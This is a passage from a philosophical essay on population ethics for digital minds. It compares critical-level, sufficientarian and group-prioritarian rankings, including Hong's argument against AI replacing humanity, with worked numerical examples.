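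By contrast, given one further mild assumption, no complete ranking that compares same-sized populations by total welfare can avoid both conclusions. Bossert and colleagues credit this result to Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, and it is related to the broader impossibility theorems associated with Arrhenius. Critical bands avoid the result by leaving some outcomes unranked.

If a ranking of this kind avoids the sadistic conclusion, it cannot make Add worse than Keep, so it cannot firmly reject the mass creation of marginal minds. For Keep to be better than Add with k minds at level 1, its lead of (α − 1)k must be at least h(k). But to guarantee that adding suffering minds is never better than adding happy ones, h(k) must be at least |α|k, which is larger than that lead.

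A constant threshold illustrates the first choice. Suppose α is 12.5 and the required lead is 1,000 whenever the population sizes differ by any amount. Each mind at level 1 then adds 11.5 to Keep's lead over Add, so the two are incomparable for up to 86 minds, and Keep is better for 87 or more. This may appeal to people who see nothing wrong with creating a few marginal minds but object to creating millions. However, the view again implies the sadistic conclusion, because adding one mind at −100 is better than adding 97 minds at 1.

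### Separating pleasure from suffering

Thornley proposes keeping the incomparability but locating it between the good and the bad within a life. He records these separately instead of giving each life one welfare level. In a simple version, they are amounts of happiness and suffering, and no precise amount of happiness makes up for a given amount of suffering. For illustration, he lets the weight on happiness be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on suffering. One outcome is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good on every weighting. A life with nothing good or bad in it scores zero on every weighting, so adding it leaves an outcome equally good.

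This view distinguishes between digital minds that the standard case treats alike. A simple mind with one unit of happiness and no suffering has a positive score on every weighting, so creating it makes the world better. A mind with 500 units of happiness and 499 of suffering scores between about −99 and 100, depending on the weighting, so creating it produces an outcome incomparable with the old one. Unlike minds that feel only pleasure, these mixed minds can still cancel out benefits to humans.

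On this view, adding a life that is good for its subject always improves the outcome, so the view avoids the sadistic conclusion but not the repugnant conclusion. If each human in Keep has 150 units of happiness and 50 of suffering, Replace is better on every weighting once it contains about 116,667 simple minds with one unit of happiness each. Thornley finds this less repugnant than it sounds. He thinks a nearly blank life is more like dreamless sleep with one small pleasure added, and he agrees with Parfit that we should not picture humans living on muzak and potatoes. The comparison with sleep fits the simplest digital minds fairly well.

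## Sufficiency thresholds and the addition of minds below them

With a critical level of 25, each extra mind at level 1 makes an outcome worse by 24 units, but a large enough gain for humans can outweigh this. Many sufficientarians give absolute precedence to people who have less than enough. If this precedence covers people who exist in only one of the outcomes, avoiding the creation of a single digital mind below the threshold can outweigh any loss to humans who remain above it. If it covers only people who exist either way, a sufficientarian formula can favour creating marginal minds even more strongly than prioritarianism does.

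### Three rules for people who have less than enough

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in the 1980s that what matters morally is that each person has enough, not that everyone has the same. He proposed maximizing the number of people who have enough. If the threshold for having enough, θ, is 25, the thousand humans reach it in Keep, Add and Shift, and the digital minds never do. Frankfurt's headcount therefore ranks the three outcomes as equally good, however many minds fall short. In a 2021 commentary on Torbjörn Tännsjö's book *Setting Health-Care Priorities*, the philosopher Jay Zameska finds such indifference implausible. With a threshold of 10, the headcount ranks a population with two people at −5 and one at 10 as equal to a population with four people at −5 and one at 10.

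Later sufficientarians also consider how many people fall short and by how much. In 2012 Robert Huseby defended a view on which shortfalls from a sufficient level of welfare are bad and nothing else about welfare matters. In its simplest form, we add up the shortfalls of the k people below the threshold, and the outcome with the smaller total is better:

(θ − w₁) + (θ − w₂) + … + (θ − wₖ)

The two-score ranking based on Roger Crisp's view, which Campbell Brown and others later extended, also gives weight to welfare above the threshold. In symbols, its scores for a fixed population are:

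Primary: g(min(w₁, θ)) + … + g(min(wₘ, θ))

Secondary: max(w₁, θ) + … + max(wₘ, θ)

Here min(w, θ) is the smaller of the two numbers and max(w, θ) the larger. Kamaga, Cato and Bossert (2021), in *Critical‐level Sufficientarianism*, developed a ranking that draws on population ethics. It counts each person's gain or loss from the threshold, after passing welfare through a function g:

Primary: the sum of g(w) − g(θ) over everyone below θ

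Secondary: the sum of g(w) − g(θ) over everyone at or above θ

These writers meant their formulas for people, so the scores below, which apply them to digital minds, are not published results. The threshold is 25, and g is the square root.

| Outcome | Total shortfall | Two-score ranking (primary) | Critical-level sufficientarianism (primary, then secondary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0 | 5,000 | 0, then 5,000 |
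| Add | 24n | 5,000 + n | −4n, then 5,000 |
| Shift | 24n | 5,000 + n | −4n, then 3,000 |
| Replace | 24N | N | −4N, then 0 |

On both the shortfall-only view and critical-level sufficientarianism, Keep is better than the other three outcomes, whatever the number of digital minds, because everyone in Keep has enough. Critical-level sufficientarianism ranks Add above Shift because it uses the humans' welfare as a tie-breaker, while the shortfall-only view ranks the two as equally bad, although every human is 36 units worse off in Shift.

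The two-score ranking gives the opposite result. A mind at 1 adds 1 to the primary score, and a fall from 100 to 64 leaves a human's contribution at 5. Shift is therefore better than Keep even if it contains only one digital mind. Replace is better than Keep once N exceeds 5,000, which is half the number that ordinary square-root prioritarianism requires. If the minds were exactly at the threshold, 1,001 of them would rank above the thousand humans. The formula works well when the same people exist in both outcomes, but if we apply it unchanged to different populations, it counts adding people who don't have enough as an improvement.

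Tännsjö's version of sufficientarianism has the same problem. He gives priority to the worse off up to a limit and holds that happiness above it has no moral claim on us. This amounts to using the primary score alone. Zameska calls this view weak sufficientarianism and points out that, like prioritarianism, it implies the repugnant conclusion.

### What absolute priority costs

Lexical priority protects humans from Shift, but it can also require enormous sacrifices from them. Suppose the only way to prevent the creation of one mind at level 1 is to lower every human from 100 to 25. On critical-level utilitarianism, we should let the mind exist, because preventing its creation would sacrifice 75,000 units of welfare to avoid a loss of 24. On the shortfall-only view and on critical-level sufficientarianism, lowering the humans is better, even though the mind's life would be worth living, because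 the humans would still have enough and the mind would not.

The same reasoning applies to humans below the threshold. If one of the thousand humans in Keep were at 24, an empty world would be better on both views, because it has no shortfall. Any large human population is likely to contain somebody with less than enough, so on these views it would be better if there were no future people, however many of them would flourish. The strong asymmetry has the same implication when some people have lives worse than nothing, and a threshold of 25 extends the problem to people who are glad to be alive.

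If everyone has enough, the shortfall-only view ranks a flourishing world and an empty one as equally good, since each has a total shortfall of zero. It also ranks Keep as no better than a world containing one digital mind at 26. Huseby has argued that the difficulties with his view are not fatal, and one can defend the empty world by saying that nobody in it is missing out. But a view on which the absence of all human lives is not regrettable cannot give a reason to preserve humanity's future.

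A related complaint concerns who bears a loss. In Shift, each human loses 36 units. If 480 humans instead fell from 100 to 25 and the other 520 lost nothing, the total loss would still be 36,000, and the shortfall-only view would rank the two outcomes equally. Crisp's secondary score would also be the same for both, because it is an unweighted sum. Huseby (2024) discusses this objection in *Sufficiency and the Distribution of Burdens* in connection with the costs of climate change, which a theory might allow us to place on the least well off of those who have enough. He defends a revised view that can also demand a fair distribution above the threshold.

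A positive threshold also leads to the sadistic conclusion. With a threshold of 25, as with a critical level of 25, adding one mind at −100 (a shortfall of 125) is better than adding six minds at 1 (a total shortfall of 144). Under lexical priority, nothing above the threshold can compensate for a shortfall, so adding the one mind at −100 would be better even if a million humans at 100 were added along with the six minds. A concave g that gives more weight to deep shortfalls raises the number of marginal minds needed to produce this result, but some number is always enough.

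If Replace instead contained only minds at 26, no one would be below the threshold in either Keep or Replace, so the secondary score would decide between them. If that score is the sum of welfare above 25, 75,001 such minds would be better than the humans, as with a critical level of 25. The threshold therefore protects the humans absolutely from replacement by minds at 24.99, but very little from replacement by minds slightly better off.

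### Why the critical level cannot lie below the threshold

A sufficientarian might avoid some of these drawbacks by setting the critical level below the threshold, so that adding a mind that has less than enough can still be good. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021) show in *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles* that three assumptions together rule this out.

The first assumption, strong Pareto, is that an outcome is better if someone is better off in it, nobody is worse off, and the same people exist. The second is that there is a critical level that stays constant whoever else exists. The third, absolute priority, is that one outcome is better than another if the group of people below the threshold is better, regardless of who is above it. The groups can differ in size.

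Suppose the threshold is 25 and the critical level is 10. The following steps adapt their proof to these numbers:

1. Begin with one mind at level 1. Adding another mind at 10 makes the outcome neither better nor worse, because 10 is the critical level.
2. If the added mind is at 20 instead, strong Pareto makes the outcome better. Two minds at 1 and 20 are therefore better than one mind at 1.
3. All of these minds are below the threshold, so absolute priority preserves the verdict whatever we add above it. Add a human at 100 to the first outcome, and a human at 100 and a mind at 30 to the second. The outcome with levels 1, 20 and 100 must then be better than the one with levels 1, 30 and 100.
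4. The two outcomes can contain the same three individuals, one of whom is at 20 in the first and 30 in the second. Strong Pareto therefore makes the second outcome better, which contradicts the third step.

The contradiction arises because the mind at 20 adds value to the first outcome below the threshold, where value has priority. When its welfare rises to 30, it is no longer below the threshold, so that value disappears, and nothing the mind adds above the threshold can make up for this. The contradiction does not arise if every life below the threshold counts as a loss, because reaching the threshold then removes a loss. So the critical level must be at least as high as the threshold.

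Sufficientarians who accept lexical priority must therefore treat each marginal mind as a bad addition unless the threshold is at or below level 1. But this result depends on giving absolute priority to people below the threshold even when the populations differ. The two-score ranking avoids it by applying that priority only when both populations contain the same people. If we subtract the threshold from each entry in its secondary score, the ranking has a threshold of 25 and a critical level of zero, and it still satisfies strong Pareto. The drawback is that Shift with a single mind is then better than Keep.

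The critical level can also be higher than the threshold. Earlier sufficientarian theories had treated the two as equal, at least implicitly, but Bossert and his co-authors see no reason why they should be. The threshold marks the point at which people's fundamental needs are met, which is a different matter from when the world is better for containing another person. Their general formula keeps the primary score for people below θ and changes the secondary score to:

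the sum of g(w) − g(c) over everyone at or above θ

Suppose θ is 25, c is 50, and the secondary score is unweighted. A mind at 26 has enough, so it adds no shortfall, but it subtracts 24 from the secondary score. Replace is then worse than Keep, however many minds at 26 it creates. It would take more than 50,000 minds at 51 to outrank the thousand humans. The higher critical level applies to humans too, so a person at 40 would have enough but still make the world slightly worse by existing.

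Under the general formula, the best distribution for a fixed population with plenty of resources is the one that maximizes weighted welfare while keeping everyone at or above the threshold. Bossert and colleagues cite experiments by Frohlich and Oppenheimer in which participants supported this kind of rule more than either utilitarianism or a rule based only on the welfare of the worst-off person. These results are some evidence that people find thresholds attractive for sharing resources, but weaker evidence about creating additional people, which raises the separate question of the critical level.

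### Avoiding both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions

Bossert and colleagues also work out which of their rankings avoid the repugnant and sadistic conclusions. A ranking avoids the repugnant conclusion if its critical level is above zero. It avoids the sadistic conclusion if its threshold is zero, or if its threshold is below zero and its critical level is zero. A ranking therefore avoids both only if its threshold is zero and its critical level is positive. Ordinary critical-level sufficientarianism cannot avoid both, because it sets the threshold and the critical level at the same value.

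To see how the combination works in the standard case, let θ be 0 and c be 25, and let the secondary score be the sum of w − 25 over everyone at or above zero. Nobody in the standard case has a negative level, so the primary scores are all zero and the ranking is the same as under critical-level utilitarianism. Keep is best, however many marginal minds the other options contain. But if we compare adding six minds at 1 with adding one mind at −100, only the second option has a shortfall from zero, so its primary score makes it worse. Adding marginal minds makes the world worse, but adding any number of them, even six billion, is better than adding one mind that suffers.

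This ranking compares every pair of outcomes, unlike the critical bands that avoid both conclusions by leaving some pairs unranked. The impossibility result for complete rankings does not apply to it, because that result assumes that we compare populations of the same size by their total welfare. With lexical priority below zero, a small amount of suffering can outweigh any amount of happiness, so a population with higher total welfare can rank below another of the same size.

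Suppose a thousand humans have lives at 100, and we can prevent the existence of one digital mind at −1 only by lowering all of the humans to 0. The humans would have no shortfall at 0, so the ranking favours lowering them. Preventing the digital mind's existence outweighs the loss of everything that makes the human lives worth living, even though the digital mind's life might contain many good things and only very slightly more bad. The ranking also implies that a project that created a billion minds at 100 and one at −1 would make the world worse.

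A smaller oddity also arises just above the threshold. With c at 25, adding one life at 0 subtracts 25, and adding two minds at 1 subtracts 48. It is therefore better to create one being whose life has no value for it than two beings who each have a little pleasure. Anyone who dislikes the sadistic conclusion may dislike this result too, although the two differ because a life at 0 is not bad for its subject.

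A threshold of zero also keeps little of the original idea of sufficiency. Frankfurt and Crisp were concerned about people who have less than enough, and a person can have far less than enough and still have a life worth living. If the threshold is zero, someone in severe poverty at level 5 has no lexical priority over someone at 100. The view is closer to a critical-level theory that gives absolute weight to preventing bad lives. Some people will find that attractive, especially if they worry about mass-producing minds that suffer, but the usual arguments for helping people reach a decent standard of living don't support it.

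### Counting how many people fall short

Zameska proposes a different ranking, which he calls revised lexical sufficientarianism. It compares outcomes first by how few people are below the threshold, then by how small their total shortfall is, and only then by welfare above the threshold. Adding anyone below the threshold therefore always makes an outcome worse. The view also ranks an outcome with two people at −10 above an outcome with one person at −100 and another at −1,000. If the threshold is 10, both outcomes have two people below it, but the total shortfalls are 40 and 1,120.

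In the standard case, Keep has nobody below the threshold, so it beats every alternative. Zameska uses this feature to answer Tännsjö's argument for the repugnant conclusion. Tännsjö starts with a world of extremely happy people, adds some who are slightly worse off, and then evens out the welfare levels so that the worse off gain more than the better off lose. Repeating these steps leads to an enormous population with lives barely worth living. Tännsjö thinks that the new people have no reasonable complaint about being added. Zameska replies that they do if their lives are insufficiently good, so we can accept the steps only as long as they leave nobody below the threshold.

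Zameska adds that a threshold helps us judge how bad the final world is. If its inhabitants are below the threshold, the world is very bad. If they are above it, they have decent lives and the world is not repugnant. This test would be useful, but it depends on where the threshold lies, which he does not try to settle.

It is also unclear what complaint a marginal digital mind could have. On Nebel's account, a person has a complaint only if some alternative would have been better for her, and a mind at welfare level 1 may have had no better alternative, especially if it has little capacity for welfare. *Towards A Multispecies Population Ethics* (2022) extends sufficientarianism to non-human beings, with a threshold for a flourishing life. If a simple mind can flourish at level 1, creating it adds no shortfall. If it has to meet a human standard, every such mind falls short by 24 units, and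 better circumstances could not reduce the shortfall.

Zameska's first clause has a further problem in these cases. Because it gives priority to having fewer people below the threshold, it implies that adding one mind at −100 is better than adding two at 1, and this would hold even if the one were at −1,000,000 and the two were at 24.99. This is a more extreme form of the sadistic conclusion than the one that follows from adding up shortfalls, where adding minds at 1 is worse than adding one at −100 only if there are at least six of them.

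The general formula of Bossert and colleagues allows positions in between. We can measure the losses of people below the threshold from a reference level above the threshold. Each of these people then counts for a fixed amount in addition to their shortfall. If losses are plain differences in welfare and the threshold is 25, two minds at 1 become worse than one at −100 once the reference level exceeds 102. As the reference level rises without limit, the number of people below the threshold matters increasingly, and the primary criterion approaches Frankfurt's. Bossert and colleagues point out that any reference level above the threshold conflicts with the idea that a transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person is an improvement even if the donor falls slightly below the threshold.

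Zameska mainly considers an objection about people who will exist whatever we do. In Richard Arneson's example, we can either raise millions of people from hellish lives to nearly the threshold or raise one person from just below it to just above it. A view that gives lexical priority to crossing the threshold favours helping the one person. Zameska accepts that this is deeply counterintuitive but thinks that rejecting lexical priority has results at least as bad.

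His example comes from Yitzhak Benbaji. A disease will kill 100,000 young people in two days. We can develop a medicine that gives one of them a normal life, or a medicine that gives all 100,000 one very pleasant day, and the pleasant days contain more welfare in total. Prioritarianism and weak sufficientarianism favour the pleasant days, and if the group were large enough, they would favour giving each person just a few pleasant minutes. Lexical priority favours the normal life, because it brings someone above the threshold.

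Benbaji's case resembles a choice between running one digital mind for a long time and running many for a day each, so people who share Zameska's reaction have a reason to resist adding up tiny lives. Zameska's view prevents any number of pleasant days from outweighing a full life, but it still lets tiny shortfalls add up, so two nearly sufficient lives can outweigh one of extreme suffering. Someone who objects to aggregation in Benbaji's case would probably object to this too.

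### Small differences at the threshold

A sufficiency threshold also makes some rankings change abruptly. Two outcomes might contain the same thousand humans and the same digital mind. In the first, the humans are at 26 and the mind is at 25. In the second, the humans are at 100 and the mind is at 24.999. Under lexical priority, the first is better because nobody in it is below the threshold. If we raise the mind in the second outcome by 0.001, the second becomes much better than the first.

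Cato and Chung (2025), in *Welfarism and continuity in ethical theory*, argue that such jumps are a real drawback. A ranking is continuous if an outcome that is better than another is also better than everything sufficiently similar to the other. They think continuity matters because nobody can measure well-being exactly, and an ethical theory should not reverse its verdict because of a tiny measurement error. The worry is greater for digital minds, since there is no established way to place them on a human welfare scale. If we estimated the welfare of each of a billion minds at 25 and it was really 24.99, critical-level sufficientarianism would switch from treating their addition as neutral to treating it as worse than any loss that left the humans with enough.

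Cato and Chung's paper continues a debate that began in 2017, when Chung proposed a form of utilitarianism as an alternative to sufficientarianism. Ben Davies replied that two outcomes can be almost the same in welfare but differ in other ways that matter, such as whether people chose their circumstances, so he thinks sufficientarians can reject continuity in welfare and still accept a more general kind. Cato and Chung answer that his examples count against the view that only welfare matters, not against continuity. If autonomy matters too, we can hold it fixed and ask whether the ranking changes smoothly with welfare. They also prove that a headcount of people with enough is discontinuous even if "enough" depends on a combination of welfare and other goods.

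Lasse Nielsen answers the objection by arguing that some values can be fully satisfied. Once a person is autonomous, for example, more resources might not make her more autonomous, so it would be misleading to keep assigning higher numbers as her resources grow. Cato and Chung accept for the sake of argument that some values work this way, but they deny that this justifies a jump in value at the threshold. Autonomy could rise steadily with a person's resources and then level off, which would be continuous. A sufficientarian would need a separate reason to think that a mind gains something of overriding importance exactly when it reaches the threshold.

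Some sufficientarians accept the implications of strict priority. Cato and Chung quote Crisp's reply that these implications may seem less implausible once we recognize that the threshold is where compassion no longer applies. Huseby acknowledges that his principle might waste welfare and says, "I find this cost acceptable." Crisp's reply is harder to apply to the creation of new minds, because we can feel compassion for a mind below the threshold without thinking that its existence is a misfortune.

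The debate also covers cases in which there are not enough resources for everyone. Suppose two people have 10 units between them and each needs 10 to survive. If we take 10 as the threshold and add up the square-root shortfalls from it, an equal split gives a total of about 1.85 and saving one person gives about 3.16. Minimizing the total shortfall therefore implies that we should let both die. Cato and Chung describe a way to avoid this by measuring the losses of people below the threshold from a higher reference level. In this example, saving one person becomes better when that level exceeds 20. But in choices about creating minds, a higher reference level makes it easier for a few marginal lives to outweigh one terrible one. Cato does not think that saving one person is clearly right, so he has less reason to make the change.

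### Giving more weight without absolute priority

Sufficientarians can avoid the jumps by making the priority strong but not absolute. Benbaji proposed an ordering of this kind, and Cato and Chung note that it satisfies continuity. Liam Shields claims only that our reasons to benefit people change significantly once they have enough, a view that *Shielding Sufficientarianism from the Shift* (2017) examines. *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism* (2022) defines sufficientarian views by how they prioritize benefits: some ranges have priority over others, at least two of these ranges lie on one continuum, and lower ranges on that continuum have more priority. All three claims are about benefits, so none sets a critical level.

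A simple illustrative formula counts each unit of welfare below a threshold of 25 ten times as much as a unit above it. A human at 100 has a value of 10 × 25 + 75 = 325, and a mind at 1 has a value of 10. We then subtract the value of a life at the critical level from the value of each life. The priority is no longer absolute, so the theorem above does not apply and the critical level can be below the threshold.

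| Critical level | What each mind at 1 adds | Standard case | Minds at 1 needed to be worse than one at −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −240 | Keep is best | 6 |
| 10 | −90 | Keep is best | 13 |
| 0 | +10 | Shift beats Keep above 3,600 minds, Replace above 32,500 | no number is enough |

With a critical level of 25, adding one mind at level 1 is as bad as each human losing 0.24 units, instead of being worse than all of them falling to 25. It takes 313 such minds to be as bad as that fall. With a critical level of 10, adding a mind at 15 is good even though it has less than enough, while adding a mind at 1 is bad. Absolute priority ruled out this combination of judgements. Both versions still imply the sadistic conclusion, since weighting all welfare below 25 equally does not distinguish marginal lives from terrible ones.

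A critical level of zero avoids the sadistic conclusion, but it makes adding marginal minds good and gives their welfare ten times the weight of an equal gain to a human above the threshold. Shift is then better than Keep with only a tenth as many marginal minds as total utilitarianism would require.

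## Valuing humans and digital minds as separate groups

The critical levels and sufficiency thresholds described above apply to humans and digital minds alike. Another approach treats the two as separate groups, so that the value of a life or a benefit depends partly on the group it belongs to. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, uses this idea to argue that AI should not replace humanity, even if digital minds would get far more welfare from the same resources.

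Hong sets aside, without rejecting, arguments against replacement that appeal to rights or to goods other than welfare. He assumes that only welfare has value and that we ought to bring about the best outcome, and he tries to show that someone who accepts both assumptions can still want humanity to continue.

### Beneficent Replacement

Suppose the resources that sustain one happy human could instead sustain ten digital minds, each with 100 times the human's welfare. According to a principle Hong calls Beneficent Replacement, such a swap always improves the outcome. If we start with a hundred humans and make the swap a hundred times, we end with a thousand digital minds and no humans. If every swap is an improvement and betterness is transitive, the final population is better than all the earlier ones.

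On the scale of the standard case, ten digital minds at 10,000 each replace one human at 100. Total welfare rises by 99,900, and average welfare rises too. When welfare is weighted by its square root, the human contributes 10 and the ten minds contribute 1,000, so prioritarians also approve of the replacement. Hong adds that ignoring all welfare above the best human level would not help, because ten lives at that level still count for more than one.

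Critical-level utilitarians have the same problem. With a critical level of 25, the swap replaces a contribution of 75 with one of 99,750. The swap would be a loss only if the critical level exceeded 11,100, but then every human life would make the world much worse. Among the existing views Hong considers, only strong person-affecting views resist Beneficent Replacement, because they treat populations with different members as incomparable. They therefore give no reason to prefer a future with humans to one without.

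If the human were instead replaced by 100,000 minds at level 1, total welfare would rise by the same amount. Total utilitarians and prioritarians would still approve, but a critical level of 25 would make the swap a large loss, and average welfare would fall. Hong's example is therefore a harder case for critical-level and average views than the creation of marginal minds is.

### Weighting each group's total

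Hong's own view, group prioritarianism, adds up the welfare in each group, applies a concave function g to each total, and then adds the results:

g(total human welfare) + g(total digital welfare)

A benefit therefore counts for less if the recipient's group already has a high total, even if the recipient is badly off.

Hong motivates this with three examples. In the first, two equally qualified and equally well-off people apply for a job, and one belongs to a historically marginalised group. In the second, two groups are now equally well off, but one oppressed the other in the past. In the third, a new mall would give 1,000 humans an extra unit of welfare each per year, but building it would destroy a habitat where 100 polar bears could have five units each. The mall produces twice as much welfare, yet many people would want to save the bears. Hong thinks fairness between groups can explain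 our judgements in all three cases, though we might instead explain them by appealing to diversity, justice and biodiversity respectively.

The polar bear example does not clearly support his view. Many people would want to save the species even if the bears' lives were neither good nor bad for the bears, and their concern would then not be about the group's welfare.

Hong then asks how to divide a fixed stock of resources if digital minds produce 1,000 times as much welfare per unit as humans do. If humans get x percent of the resources and digital minds get y percent, the score with the square root is:

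√x + √(1000y), where x + y = 100

The score is highest when y is 1,000 times x, because moving a little more to either group would gain nothing. Humans then get about 0.1% of the resources. If digital minds were 10,000 times as efficient, humans would get about 0.01%, the share Shulman and Bostrom give them in a suggested compromise. With the natural logarithm, each group gets half however efficient digital minds are, because ln(1000y) equals ln(1000) + ln(y), and the constant does not affect the best division.

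The human share is about a thousandth with the square root and a half with the logarithm, and the theory doesn't specify which function to use. The square root also gives only a weak reason to leave humans even that thousandth, because giving everything to the digital minds lowers the score by just 0.05%, from about 316.39 to about 316.23. With the logarithm, the score falls without limit as either group's total approaches zero, so no gain for digital minds could make up for leaving humans with nothing.

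### Large groups of marginal minds

Hong's calculation concerns digital minds with superb lives, but his formula depends only on each group's total welfare. A hundred thousand minds at level 1 have the same total as ten at level 10,000, so the formula gives the same best division of resources for both populations if they take the same resources to run. The figures below extend his formula to marginal minds.

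Suppose there are already a thousand humans at level 100 and some digital minds at level 1, and we can create more such minds by lowering every human to 64. The human total falls from 100,000 to 64,000, and its square root falls by about 63.2. The table shows roughly how many additional digital minds are needed to offset the fall in the square root.

| Digital minds that already exist | Square root of group totals | Logarithm of group totals | Total utilitarianism |
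|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 16,650 | 5,625 | 36,000 |
| 64,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 130,500 | 562,500 | 36,000 |

Humans get more protection as the digital population grows, whereas under the other additive views each additional mind counts the same however many there are. But until the digital total reaches 64,000, humans get less protection than under total utilitarianism, because a smaller digital population is the worse-off group and the formula gives priority to enlarging it. At 64,000 the two views agree whatever g is, because the change would swap the two groups' totals.

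Hong notes that we could instead add up welfare within each group in a prioritarian way, and he thinks this makes little difference. It matters more for marginal minds, since humans would then get a smaller share alongside them than alongside extremely happy minds. If we take the square root of each individual's welfare before adding up the group, the 100,000 minds at level 1 count for 10,000 times as much as a human, while the ten minds at 10,000 count for only 100 times as much. If we then take the square root of the group totals as before, the best human share is about 0.01% in the first case and 1% in the second.

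### Adding the first digital minds

Both groups already exist in these examples. If we also used the formula to compare worlds with different groups, simply dividing people up could count as an improvement. Hong imagines a society with a total welfare of 1,000 that oppresses bald people slightly, so that they become a separate group. With the square root, one group with 1,000 units scores about 31.6, while two groups with 500 each score about 44.7. Even if the oppression were more severe, the division would count as an improvement as long as the bald group's total stayed above about 86.

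To avoid this, Hong adopts the Strong Group-Affecting Principle, on which worlds that contain different groups are incomparable. Keep contains only humans, so it is incomparable with Add, Shift and Replace. The principle therefore does not count against creating the first digital minds, even if doing so makes humans worse off. For example, Keep would be incomparable with Shift even if Shift contained only one digital mind and left every human at 1.

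By contrast, Bostrom (2001), in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, proposes a direct restriction that we ought not to create new beings if we expect them to harm the interests of existing people. This principle would rule out Shift if the humans already existed, but as a rule about actions, it does not imply that Shift is a worse outcome.

Hong's view gives more guidance once humans and digital minds both exist. Humanity already exists, so every possible future belongs to a world that includes the human group. A future in which digital minds replace humans is therefore comparable with one in which both groups continue, and it can be worse. But a future with only humans remains incomparable with either of these. So someone could create digital minds without making the world worse, and then have a reason not to let them replace humans completely.

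Hong also considers a weaker principle, on which effects on groups are only one of several things that make an outcome better or worse. On that principle, oppressing bald people could make the world worse, but the greater total welfare of digital minds might justify replacing humanity. He prefers the strong version "in the interests of humanity", and accepts that forming a new group through oppression would then make the world neither better nor worse.

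### Which groups count

Hong's view would become ordinary prioritarianism if every individual were a separate group, and total utilitarianism if everyone belonged to a single group. The human share therefore depends on how we divide individuals into groups. Hong suggests that relevant groups should usually differ in some feature that explains large differences in welfare, though he doesn't make this a requirement. He thinks we should still treat digital minds with human levels of welfare as a distinct group, as we might treat a linguistic minority, and that we should provide for humans if they become the minority.

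This leaves room for arbitrary groups, such as everyone with exactly the same welfare as a person called Bob. Hong replies that we cannot identify the relevant groups without using our judgements about which redistributions would be improvements. He compares this with David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, on which we decide how similar two possible worlds are partly by asking which counterfactual statements are true. We can exclude Bob's group because it would be absurd to favour people for belonging to it. This is a reasonable way to develop a theory, but it makes the argument less persuasive to anyone who doubts that humans deserve separate treatment, because that judgement is one of the theory's starting points.

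Digital minds might also form many groups. Shulman and Bostrom point out that some might differ from each other more than a human mind differs from a cat's. Hong's test would probably separate insect-like minds from human-like ones. Suppose the million existing minds at level 1 formed 100 equal groups. With the square root, about 12,700 further minds, spread evenly across the groups, would make up for the human loss, compared with 130,500 if all the digital minds formed one group. If a company created an entirely new kind of mind, the result would be incomparable with the world before, so on this view it would not be worse, however much humans lost as a result.

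Hong considers a version of this problem in which every new set of digital minds forms its own group. He replies that we could not really do this, because we would have to give each group completely different social treatment. That may rule out millions of groups, but treating a few hundred kinds of digital mind differently would be far less demanding.

### How much history matters

Group totals include past lives, so what we should do now can depend on how well people lived long ago. In Hong's example, Asim and Brandon are equally well off, but Asim is Egyptian and Brandon is not. If ancient Egypt had a golden age that gave the Egyptian group a higher total, it would be better to give a chocolate bar to Brandon than to Asim. Parfit similarly objected that if we rank populations by average welfare, the happiness of ancient Egyptians could make it wrong to have children today.

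Hong thinks the result is less troubling for his view, because past happiness never makes it bad to benefit someone or to continue a group. He considers sensitivity to history an advantage, since it helps explain why a group might deserve reparations even after its members become as well off as everyone else.

However, this sensitivity could count heavily against humans, because humanity has a long past and digital minds would start with almost none. Suppose earlier humans had a combined welfare of a million units, and we add this to the human total. If 10,000 digital minds already exist, creating only about 3,760 more would make up for lowering the welfare of each of a thousand humans from 100 to 64. Without counting earlier humans, it would take about 16,650 more.

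The effect on the division of resources is larger. With the square root and digital minds that are 1,000 times as efficient, giving a unit of resources to humans does more good only once total digital welfare is more than a million times total human welfare. If the human total includes everyone who has ever lived, all further resources might go to digital minds for a very long time. Counting only future welfare would avoid this, but it would also remove Hong's explanation of reparations.

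### Neglecting the masses

Hong finds another objection more worrying. In the example, a handful of royals have fabulous lives, and an enormous number of other people have lives barely worth living. We can either double the welfare of everyone in the larger group or create one new royal whose life is just okay. If g is concave enough and the larger group is big enough, group prioritarianism favours creating the royal.

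Neither function in Hong's own calculations is concave enough to produce this result. With the square root, doubling a group's total adds more to the score the larger the group is. With the logarithm, doubling always adds about 0.69, while one mediocre life adds very little to the royals' total. A function such as minus one divided by the total does produce the result. If five royals are at 1,000 and the new one would be at 50, creating the new royal is better than doubling the larger group once that group contains more than 252,500 people at level 1.

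The square root still reverses the priority that prioritarians usually give to badly off individuals. With a thousand humans at 100 and a million digital minds at 1, a small gain for one human counts about three times as much as the same gain for one digital mind. Under ordinary square-root prioritarianism, the digital mind's gain would count ten times as much as the human's. The digital mind loses its priority because there are so many like it, even though the others don't make its life better.

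Hong considers adding up welfare within each group using a variable-value view, on which extra lives matter less as a population grows. He also considers accepting the result. He points out that humans are the fortunate few compared with insects, so a theory that always favoured the masses might give all our resources to insects or to swarms of simple AI systems. But humans are the masses compared with extremely happy digital minds, so a theory that always favoured the few would also leave us with nothing. He presents group prioritarianism as a reasonable middle ground between these two kinds of theory.

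Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) also discuss the demands from below in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of recent books by Jonathan Birch, Jeff Sebo and Webb Keane. They note that more and more scientists think insects may be sentient, and that some AI systems could soon be sentient too.

### Different critical levels for different species

We could give each group its own critical level instead of weighting group totals. In *Multi-species population ethics with critical levels*, Cato and Ishida (2022) do this for humans and other animals by subtracting one level from each human's welfare and another from each animal's, then adding the results. Their formula could be extended to digital minds, though one might object that digital minds are too varied to count as a species.

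Cato and Ishida show that three conditions guarantee a constant critical level for each species. First, for each species, there must be at least one population to which adding a member at some welfare level makes the outcome neither better nor worse. Second, the ranking of two outcomes must not depend on individuals who are the same in both. Third, exchanging the welfare levels of two members of the same species must make no difference. If exchanging the levels of a human and an animal also makes no difference, both species must have the same critical level.

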